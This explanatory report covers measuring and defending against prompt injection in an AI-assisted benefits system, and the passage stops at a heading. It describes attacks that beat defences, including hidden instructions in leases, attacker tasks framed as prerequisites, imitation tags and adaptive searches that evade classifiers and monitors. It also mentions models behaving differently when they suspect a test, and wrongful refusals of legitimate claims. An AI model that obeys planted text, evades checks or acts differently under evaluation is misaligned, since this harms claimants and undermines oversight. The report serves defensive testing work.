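At temperature 0 the same text should produce the same answer, but on most servers it does not always do so. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The token scores for a caseworker's request can therefore vary slightly with how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that variation can change which one the model outputs, which then affects the rest of the answer.

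A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt on standard software produced 80 different texts. With batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

However, a model can change its wording without changing its decision. Kadadekar (2026) varied the batch conditions for three small models in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* and, after checking suspect cases by hand, estimated that about 0.16% of decisions really changed. In a separate test of 55 cases that had looked sensitive, 22 changed label on standard software and none did with batch-invariant kernels. The changes occur mostly in borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these arithmetic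 differences matter most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

Removing all this variation takes both a fixed seed, which deals with random sampling, and batch-invariant software, which deals with variation from the server (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Batch-invariant software slows the server. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens a second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931, but adding one that required exact repeatability instead cut it to about 415, because the whole batch had to use the slower software. An agency that rents its model from a supplier will usually have to accept some variation and measure it under the settings it uses in practice.

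### From one attempt to many

The basic measure is the attack success rate per attempt, *p*. If 6 of 300 planted instructions lead to an approval that the specification forbids, *p* is 2%. Testers have to define success first, because counting drafts that recommend approval will give a different rate from counting payments that the system writes to the database.

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

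1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A rate of 1% sounds low, but over 100 independent attempts it gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The agency needs the opposite, a correct response every time. If each response is correct with probability *q*, the chance that all *k* are correct is

*q*ᵏ

If *q* is 95%, the system handles all ten planted leases correctly about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. If the agency expects 1,000 planted documents a year and wants a 90% chance of a year without a failure, the system can fail on no more than about one planted document in 9,500.

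No ordinary test can demonstrate a rate that low. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero, and the usual way to limit it is to find the value of *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

If none of *n* attempts succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 attempts. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and lowering it to the agency's one in 9,500 would take more than 28,000. When Zhou and colleagues checked for chance effects, they found no changes in 370 requests but could report only an upper limit of 1.0%, using a slightly stricter calculation.

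### When attempts are not independent

These formulas assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. An attacker who learns from failures breaks the second assumption. In an invented example, the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure adds one percentage point to the chance of the next. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then about 43%, compared with under 10% if the attacker learned nothing. Liu and colleagues include attacks in which software sends a candidate instruction to the model, measures how far the output is from the one the attacker wants, adjusts the instruction and tries again. An attacker with a copy of an open model can do this on their own computer, in which case the agency's logs contain only the finished version.

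Attempts also differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose one hidden line in 100 always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who repeats a randomly chosen line 100 times still has a 1% chance of success, because repeating a line gives the same result. If he tries all 100 lines, he is certain to succeed. The average alone therefore isn't enough to work out a persistent attacker's chance of success. Larsen's results lie between these extremes. In about 13% of request-model combinations, the model complied at least once in 20 runs, and for half of those the expected wait for a first compliance was two tries or fewer.

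This is why 300 repeats of one prompt are not 300 separate tests. They give a good estimate of how the system responds to that prompt, but it remains a single example of what an attacker might write. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If a test contains *n* runs, with *m* repeats of each prompt, then

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the repeats of one prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 prompts, ten repeats of each and a ρ of 0.5, 300 runs are worth about 55 independent ones. If none succeeds, the limit on the success rate is then about 5% and not 1%. A test with no successes can't reveal ρ, so the tester has to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

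Published studies have the same problem. The 1,220 steps in the guard experiment came from only 58 instructions, and the paper acknowledges that its error margins are probably too narrow. On one Turkish translation, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the steps to blocking 92%, so a different choice of 58 instructions might have changed its average noticeably. Zhou and colleagues calculated that five independent trials at the rates they observed would have produced unsafe answers to 26% to 58% of requests. The actual figures were 12% to 28%, because a request that got an unsafe answer in one wording tended to get one in others.

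It is still worth repeating each attack, because otherwise a tester can't tell whether answers differ because of random sampling or sensitivity to wording. But after a few repeats of each, the agency learns more from writing new attacks.

### Agreement and wrongful refusals

To measure whether the system treats equivalent inputs alike, a tester groups them, for example by putting one planted instruction in five languages together, and counts the groups in which every member gets the required response. Partial agreement is also useful, and Larsen's Safety Stability Index measures it as the share of runs that give the most common response. If 16 of 20 runs give the same response, the score is 0.8. Agreement alone doesn't show that a response is right, so it helps to separate the requests a model always refused, those it never refused, and mixed cases, as Zhou and colleagues do. Mixed cases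 made up 38.6% of the total for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 15% and 18% for the two GPT models.

A system could score perfectly on attacks by holding every document it receives. The agency therefore has to measure wrongful refusals, meaning the share of legitimate inputs that the system refuses or holds. One guard that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested, Gemma 4 12B, blocked every unsafe step in English but also blocked 30% of the safe ones. Wrongful refusals also vary with wording. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts and found that models answered the original but refused at least one reworded version for between 6% and 18% of the prompts, depending on the model.

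A low rate of wrongful refusals can create a lot of work, because honest documents far outnumber those with planted instructions. Suppose the agency receives 100,000 documents a year, 100 of which contain a planted instruction, and the system correctly holds 95 of those. If it also holds 2% of the honest documents, caseworkers receive 1,998 mistaken holds, and about 95% of the documents they review are honest. After so many false alarms, they may start to approve documents without reading them. The specification should set a limit for wrongful refusals as well as for successful attacks, and the agency should test both on the same version with the same settings.

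### Metamorphic testing

Most software tests compare the output with a known right answer. Testers of AI systems often don't have one. For example, nobody may know exactly what a good draft decision on a complicated claim looks like. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) calls this the test oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, one of the techniques in the ETSI report, avoids this problem by comparing two outputs with each other. The tester changes an input in a way that should not alter the response, then checks that the response stays the same. The rule that links the change in input to the expected result is called a metamorphic relation. This is a practical way to look for violations of the condition that Pant and colleagues call Semantic-Faithful Control, but passing any number of tests does not prove that the condition holds.

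Because the test inputs need no labelled answers, as *LLMORPH* (2026) notes of its own testing tool, the agency could use thousands of old case files once it had dealt with the privacy questions. Researchers have also collected many relations to choose from. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) cites one collection of 191 for language tasks and a multilingual safety test that uses seven. Its own method starts from the safety claims in a model's documentation and uses them to decide what to test and when a refusal is the right answer. The agency can do the same with its response specification. Three checks for the benefits system might be:

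| Starting input | Change | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A lease with a hidden line telling the system to approve the claim | Translate the hidden line into Polish, Turkish and Amharic | The system holds the draft, shows the passage to a caseworker and writes nothing to the database |
| The same lease, 40 pages long | Move the hidden line to the first page, a middle page and the last page | As above |
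| An honest claim with a payslip and a doctor's letter | Rescan the documents, change the font and alter the spacing | The system drafts the same decision for the same amount and holds nothing |

The third check detects wrongful refusals. A system that holds every document would pass the first two checks and fail the third, but only if the tester compares the results with the specification as well as with each other. If the system wrongly held the honest claim both before and after the change, the two results would match and the tester would miss the error.

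Each check should change only one thing, or the tester won't know what caused a failure. The change also has to preserve the meaning, which rewording doesn't always do. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a model classified 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions as keeping the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Someone who reads Polish should confirm that the translated line is still an instruction to approve the claim.

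Random sampling complicates the comparison because the system may give two different answers to the same lease. To account for this, a tester can use many leases and count the changes in each direction. When Zhou and colleagues translated their requests into Chinese for GPT-4o-mini, 24 answers changed from safe to unsafe and 2 changed from unsafe to safe. If translation had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least that lopsided would happen about once in 100,000 tries.

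### Errors by the judge

Someone or something has to decide whether each response was correct. For thousands of responses the judge is often another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. In Larsen's study, two judge models labelled the same 35,005 responses and agreed on 89.1% of them. That is less impressive than it looks, because most responses were refusals and judges who often say "refusal" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

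κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. For Larsen's judges, *p*ₑ is about 71%, which gives a kappa of 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A judge can also give different labels to identical text. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models, produced exactly the same text in all five runs at temperature 0, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them. Kadadekar found a larger problem when he reviewed 63 cases in which automatic scoring had detected a changed decision. Only 17 were real changes. In the other 46, the scorer had mistaken something else, such as a reworded refusal, for a changed decision. These errors help explain why Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests changed label at temperature 0 while Zhou and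 colleagues found no new unsafe answers, though the two studies also used different models and labels.

Judge error does the most damage when successful attacks are rare. If the judge recognises a share *s* of real successes and wrongly reports a share *f* of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly reports 2% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then about 2.9%, and most of the reported successes are actually failures. With good estimates of *s* and *f*, a tester can reverse the formula to recover *p*, but a small error in *f* can greatly distort the estimate when *p* is similarly small.

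The estimates have to come from people who label a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues had one person label 185 responses this way. Agreement between that person and the judge on unsafe answers, measured by kappa, was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text. A judge that is less accurate in some languages can make the system look inconsistent when it isn't, so the agency's sample should cover every language it tests.

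A judge model is also open to prompt injection. The specification requires the benefits system to quote the hidden line when it shows the passage to a caseworker, so a judge grading that reply also reads the line and may follow it. The agency can avoid this risk for many of the required responses by having an ordinary program check the database log and the case file. The judge model is then needed only for questions such as whether a refusal named the right rule.

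## Checking inputs and training the model to resist them

An unauthorised input faces two defences before it can cause any action. The agency's software checks it on arrival, and the model's training should make the model resist whatever the checks miss. Some checks apply fixed rules and always give the same result for the same file. The others, like the model itself, are probabilistic, and how often they fail depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

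### Checks on arrival

The software first authenticates a caseworker by comparing her password, and ideally a one-time code from her phone, with its records. It then gives her session an identity and a role. It can also authenticate some documents. An employer's payroll program can digitally sign a payslip with a secret key, and the agency's software checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the payslip came from the employer and that nobody has changed it since. A signed document can still be harmful, because a letting agent can sign a lease that contains a hidden instruction.

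A rate limit counts the requests from each account or claim and refuses any above a set number. This hampers attackers who learn by trial and error. It does nothing to stop an attacker who perfects an instruction on his own computer. It does little to stop a lease uploaded from fifty tenants' accounts, because each tenant uploads it only once.

The software can also check each file's true type, reject files that are too large, and remove parts that a caseworker would never see, such as comments and metadata. A more thorough method converts every page to an image and reads the text back with character-recognition software. This removes white text on a white background, because the image shows only white. It doesn't remove instructions in legible small print, and it may not remove pixel changes that make the character-recognition software misread a wage.

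### Marking the origin of text

The software that assembles a prompt can mark which words came from the system prompt, the caseworker and the lease. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted inputs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. David C notes that Microsoft found such marking makes injection harder, and that even putting outside text inside simple tags can help. Another technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the caseworker's request after the lease to keep the model focused on it. Both techniques only add text to the prompt, and the model still has to act on that text.

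It helps much less against an attacker who adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks searched by trial and error, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues, and built each batch of candidates from the best of the previous one. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could withstand attack at all, not how much computing power it would take to break.

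On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. A common technique was to present the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's task. An attacker could do this in a lease by describing a database entry as a necessary step in assessing the claim. Reminding the model of the caseworker's request doesn't help much then, because the planted step appears to serve that request.

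A wrong label can be worse than none. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that developers train models to give more weight to text under a privileged tag, so anyone who gets such a tag onto their text gives it more influence over the model. If the agency's software pasted a lease into the caseworker's message, the model would treat the letting agent's words as the caseworker's. Attackers can also plant imitation tags in a document, so the software should remove anything that resembles a tag before it adds its own.

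### Classifiers that look for attacks

A classifier scores a piece of text for how likely it is to be an attack, and the software holds everything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also holds more legitimate letters. The crudest filters search for known phrases, and David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

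Trained classifiers can recognise attacks whose exact wording they have not seen, but they too miss some attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked four of these classifiers. Three were small language models trained on both harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth was Google's Model Armor, whose design is not public. The automated search, which received each classifier's score as feedback, succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against each of the other three. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so the classifiers could not have caught them without also flagging many more harmless ones. Keeping the scores secret would slow such an attacker down, but the human participants succeeded even with limited feedback.

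Two of the twelve defences relied on a test that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably changed the model's task. The attackers got past this by redefining the task in a way that did not look like a change. MELON runs each task twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the incoming text. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of its design and 95% of the time with it, because the attacker could then write an instruction that took effect only in the first run.

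The most encouraging published results for classifiers concern jailbreaks, which are prompts a user writes to get help that the model's developer has trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. The developers use the constitution to generate many artificial examples and train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, so it can cut the answer off partway.

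Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present the successor. The earlier system had weaknesses because it judged answers in isolation, so the new one reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save money, a cheap check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. The system also uses linear probes. A typical one calculates

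score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

where *h* is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity, and *w* and *b* are values that the probe learned in training. This costs very little because the model has already computed *h*. However, an attack that gets past the cheap check never reaches the expensive one. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks it sees, the two together catch only about 90%.

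Perez and Sharma report that the system cost one-fortieth as much to run as their baseline classifier and refused only 0.05% of production traffic. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack produced answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is a strong result, but it does not mean that every attack failed, because an attack that worked on only three of the eight questions would not count as a success.

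The agency can also learn little from it about hidden instructions in leases. A classifier can recognise instructions for making a weapon in the output because they are forbidden whoever asks for them, but a draft that approves housing benefit is normal output for the agency's system. An output classifier would have to assess the claim again to find out whether a planted line had caused the approval.

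### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can also change the model itself. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this was the first training-based defence of its kind. The defence used three levels of privilege and artificial examples of conflicts, and the OpenAI researchers tried it on GPT-3.5.

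In the agency's case, a training example might contain a system prompt that requires an assessment under the current rules, a caseworker's request to assess a claim, and a lease containing an instruction to approve it. The developer supplies a correct response, which assesses the claim without following the instruction in the lease, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more likely. Reinforcement learning then rewards good responses to further examples. After training, the model receives the same tagged text as before, but the tags have more influence on its output.

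Training models to follow tagged roles is now common practice. *When Context Gets Root* adds that ordinary training data has a similar effect, because in most of its conversations the model obeys the system prompt. The 2026 work on gravity-weighted training extends the ranking to five levels. Its method trains the model to favour the better of two responses, with a heavier penalty for violations near the top of the ranking. Letting a tool's reply override a platform's safety rules therefore brings a larger penalty than letting it override a user's style preference.

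Ranking seems to work better against direct injections than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks. This is probably because a direct attack contradicts a higher-ranked instruction. If a caseworker types that the savings limit does not apply, she contradicts the system prompt. But a planted line that adds a step to the task may not contradict any instruction, which leaves no conflict for the ranking to resolve.

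The benefits system has a further difficulty, because it must follow some of the text it retrieves. The guidance library contains the benefit rules, so a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would be useless. If someone falsifies a guidance page, a well-trained model will apply the false rule. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that the model may also judge a passage more by its style than by its tag.

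### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right response anyway. In mathematical terms, the aim is to find the parameters θ that minimise

average over *x* of [ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(θ, *x*, *a*) ]

where *x* is an ordinary task, *a* is an attack from a set *A*, and *L* is a measure of how badly the model responds. The inner part looks for the worst attack on the current model, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. The two steps alternate, so the attacks improve along with the model. This applies to altered images as well as text. To protect the software that reads payslips, a developer would search for the pixel changes that cause the worst misreadings and train on those images with the correct wages.

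The method protects only against attacks similar to those in *A*. It also fails if the developer trains on a fixed collection of old attacks instead of searching for new ones. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that relied on attacks prepared in advance. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had a reported success rate of 2% against one of them, MetaSecAlign, and adaptive search raised this to 96%. Attacks on the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, succeeded every time. Many of the successful attacks imitated instructions from the system prompt. The researchers point out that training image classifiers on a fixed set of altered images also failed. Only searching for new alterations during training gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of alteration searched for.

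Large developers now automate the search for attacks. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker earns rewards for finding successful attacks and the defending model learns to resist them. The defending model must also keep completing legitimate tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits this approach for much of the model's resistance to injection.

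### What the developers' own tests show

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Outside companies supply some of the attacks. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers three settings in which hidden instructions were meant to redirect the model while it worked. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting. The safeguards were probes that inspect incoming material and, for browser use, a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

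| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 of 40, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 of 14, 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 of 129, 0 of 129 |

In coding, a persistent attacker succeeded in about a third of the scenarios when the model had no safeguards, even though a very small share of individual attempts worked. In browsing, the roughly 48 successful attempts all fell in 11 of the 129 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts worked. No attempt succeeded with safeguards, which is impressive, but a test of 129 scenarios is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

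These tests were also easier on the model than those of Nasr and colleagues in one respect, because the attacking software in the coding test had learned from earlier models before attacking Opus 5. The tests were harsh in other respects. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the exact system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

A model's resistance in one setting does not reliably predict its resistance in another. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released a month before Opus 5, failed on 0.45% of the coding attempts and 29.7% of the browsing attempts without safeguards. The gap was even wider for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding setting, while an attacker working through a graphical interface had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt, or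 57.1% with safeguards. The agency's system reads scanned letters and leases, which none of these tests included, so it needs its own tests.

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injection attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the attacks came from GPT-Red, an approach OpenAI had also used to train the model. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training, but it doesn't mention doing so for the injection tests.

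Both companies also used attacks from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. The chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and tested Opus 5 without extra safeguards, while OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, some of them newer, and tested a version of Astra with safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both cards, had a failure rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

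Gray Swan's own tracker, launched in December 2026, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest rate of successful injections, 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind (iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). The highest rates belong to models that anyone can download and run, including 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*) and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An agency that wants to run a downloadable model on its own servers, perhaps to protect medical records, may therefore have to accept one that is much easier to attack. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, though it also works with the developers it ranks. Nvidia helped build the tracker's new tests, and its model still came last for injection.

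Even a well-designed test may not predict behaviour in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict.

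### Can training make the rate low enough?

People at the laboratories have good reason to be optimistic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Between May and July 2026, the success rate of browsing attacks on Anthropic's Opus models running without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI's failure rate for indirect attacks fell by a factor of 18 from one model to the next. If these rates keep falling, the remaining risk could become smaller than others the agency already accepts, such as caseworkers' mistakes.

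David C doubts that prompt injection can ever be fixed the way SQL injection was. A parameterised query is safe whatever anyone types, but an attack success rate covers only the attacks that someone tried. He sees no distinction between instructions and data inside a model, so he expects detection, training and marking to reduce the risk but not remove it. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection's history. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had started using SQL, and became rare only after a decade of breaches.

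The laboratories do not claim that their defences will stop every attack. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for browsing attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, in a test that gave the attacker 100 attempts per scenario. PYMNTS describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk. Anthropic combines defences so that an attack has to defeat both the probes and the classifier.

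That helps, but it would multiply the protection fully only if the two layers failed independently, and one well-made attack may get past both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against combinations of guardrails. A more recent case shows how misleading a low rate can be. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of a safety setting in Claude Code, its programming tool. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack for that setting and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. He built a web page so that the ordinary steps for completing the user's request led to the harm. Because the page never told the model to do anything harmful, it left little for a detector of planted instructions to find.

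Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attempts in the Gray Swan test. At that rate, 1,000 planted documents a year would produce about two failures, and the agency would have about a 14% chance of a year without any. Its target of one failure in 9,500 is roughly 20 times stricter. The Gray Swan attacks had already worked on several models, so most letting agents who planted instructions would probably succeed less often, but one who studied the agency's system might succeed much more often. Training has made the model far better at resisting planted instructions than it was a year ago, but the agency still can't promise that none will ever work. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The agency can tolerate it only if one successful instruction is not enough to start a payment.

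## Limiting what an unauthorised input can cause

A language model cannot start a payment on its own. It produces text that names an action, such as marking claim 4471 as approved, and an ordinary program reads that text and carries out the action. The agency can therefore put checks in the program, which applies the same rule to the same request every time. Because the program never interprets the lease that misled the model, the lease's wording cannot change how the program applies the rule.

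### Permissions and fixed lists of actions

Under the principle of least privilege, each user and each program has only the permissions it needs for its job. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, advise developers to give an AI system no more access than the person using it has, and to cut that access further where they can. For the benefits system, the permissions might look like this:

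| Action the model can request | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Read a document | Allows it if the document belongs to the claim that the caseworker has open |
| Ask the employment service about a job | Sends only a name, an identity number and an employer, in fixed fields |
| Save a draft decision | Writes to a field that cannot start a payment |
| Change the account that receives the money | Allows it if the account number comes from a source the agency trusts |
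| Approve a claim or stop a payment | Always refuses, because only a caseworker can do this, on a separate screen |

Suppose a letting agent hides a line in a lease that tells the system to approve the claim and record the approval. The line gets past the filters, and the model obeys it by requesting a change of status to "approved". The program finds that the model has no permission for this action, so it refuses the write and logs the request, and no payment starts. The program refuses the write every time, whether the model obeys such lines 1% or 90% of the time and whether they are in English or Polish.

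This protection depends on how well the program is written. If two functions can change a claim's status and a developer protects only one, an attack that uses the other will work. The program should also fail closed, meaning it refuses the write if it can't reach the list of permissions.

A fixed list works best when the model doesn't need to read anything an attacker could have written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an action-selector pattern, in which the model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. This would suit a chatbot that directs applicants to the right form, but not the benefits system, which has to read leases to assess claims.

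Harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant that is allowed only to find and move files could still follow a planted instruction to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Limiting the tools allowed for each task reduces this risk. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a defence in which a model reads the user's request and picks the tools for that task, and the program disables the rest. But if the task requires both finding and moving files, both tools stay enabled.

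Isolation limits the damage from tools that can do more than their names suggest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a standard command for finding files can also run code on the files it finds. They recommend replacing it with a tool that can only search, and running generated code in a sandbox, an environment with only the outside connections it needs. The agency could run its document-conversion software in a sandbox, so that a malicious file that takes over the converter can't reach the case database.

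### Separating reading from acting

The paper's six design patterns are all meant to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. Three of them suit the benefits system particularly well.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists the actions it will take before it reads any outside data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an email. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third action, though it can change what the email says.

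The map-reduce pattern limits how much one document can affect the treatment of others. A separate copy of the model, without any tools, reads each document and replies in a fixed format, and a second step combines the replies. In one of the paper's ten case studies, each copy reads one job applicant's CV and returns details such as years of experience, and the second step ranks the candidates. An applicant can hide a line that inflates her own experience, which she could also do by lying, but she can't tell the system to reject her rivals. In the benefits system, a line in the lease could distort the rent but not the wage on the payslip. If the second step also uses a model, the format has to be strict, because a field for "other remarks" can carry an instruction in a way that a number can't.

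The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. When the privileged model needs a landlord's address from a lease, it has the quarantined model find the address and store it under a name such as $ADDRESS. The privileged model can then request a letter to $ADDRESS, and an ordinary program inserts the actual address when it sends the letter. Instructions hidden in the lease cannot reach the privileged model, but they may still cause the quarantined model to store the wrong address.

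All these patterns restrict what the system can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for specific applications and combining several patterns.

### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") in March 2025. The system builds on the dual LLM pattern and adds a check on the data that goes into each action. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how CaMeL works.

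Suppose a caseworker asks the benefits system to draft a decision on claim 4471 and to set up payment of the rent to the landlord. The privileged model sees her request and a description of the available tools, but not the lease. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

```
lease   = read_document("4471", "lease")
rent    = ask_reader("What is the monthly rent?", lease, Number)
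account = ask_reader("Which account receives the rent?", lease, Account)
draft   = apply_rules("4471", rent)
save_draft("4471", draft)
set_payee("4471", account)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. At `ask_reader`, it sends the question and the lease to the quarantined model and accepts an answer only in the stated format. If the lease contains a hidden instruction to approve the claim, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can return only a number or an account. The program has no line that approves a claim, and the lease can't add one.

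The interpreter also labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The labels follow the data, so `draft` inherits the label of `rent`. Nikolaou and colleagues, whose system extends CaMeL, rank sources from trusted to untrusted and give a computed value the rank of its least trusted ingredient. If *z* is computed from *x* and *y*, then

source(*z*) = max(source(*x*), source(*y*))

where a higher value means less trust.

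Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the action's name, its inputs and their labels. The policy allows or denies the action and gives a reason. The agency's policy for `save_draft` can allow data from a lease, because a draft has no effect until a caseworker signs it. Its policy for `set_payee` can require that the account number come from the caseworker or a register of verified landlords. If the letting agent has hidden his own account number in the lease, the interpreter blocks any `set_payee` action that uses it.

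The interpreter would also refuse if the number in the lease were the landlord's real one. The label records only where a value came from, not whether it is true, so the caseworker has to confirm correct account numbers too. The system as a whole is not repeatable, because the privileged model may write a different program each time it gets the same request, but the interpreter will apply the same policy to each program.

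### How well CaMeL completes its tasks

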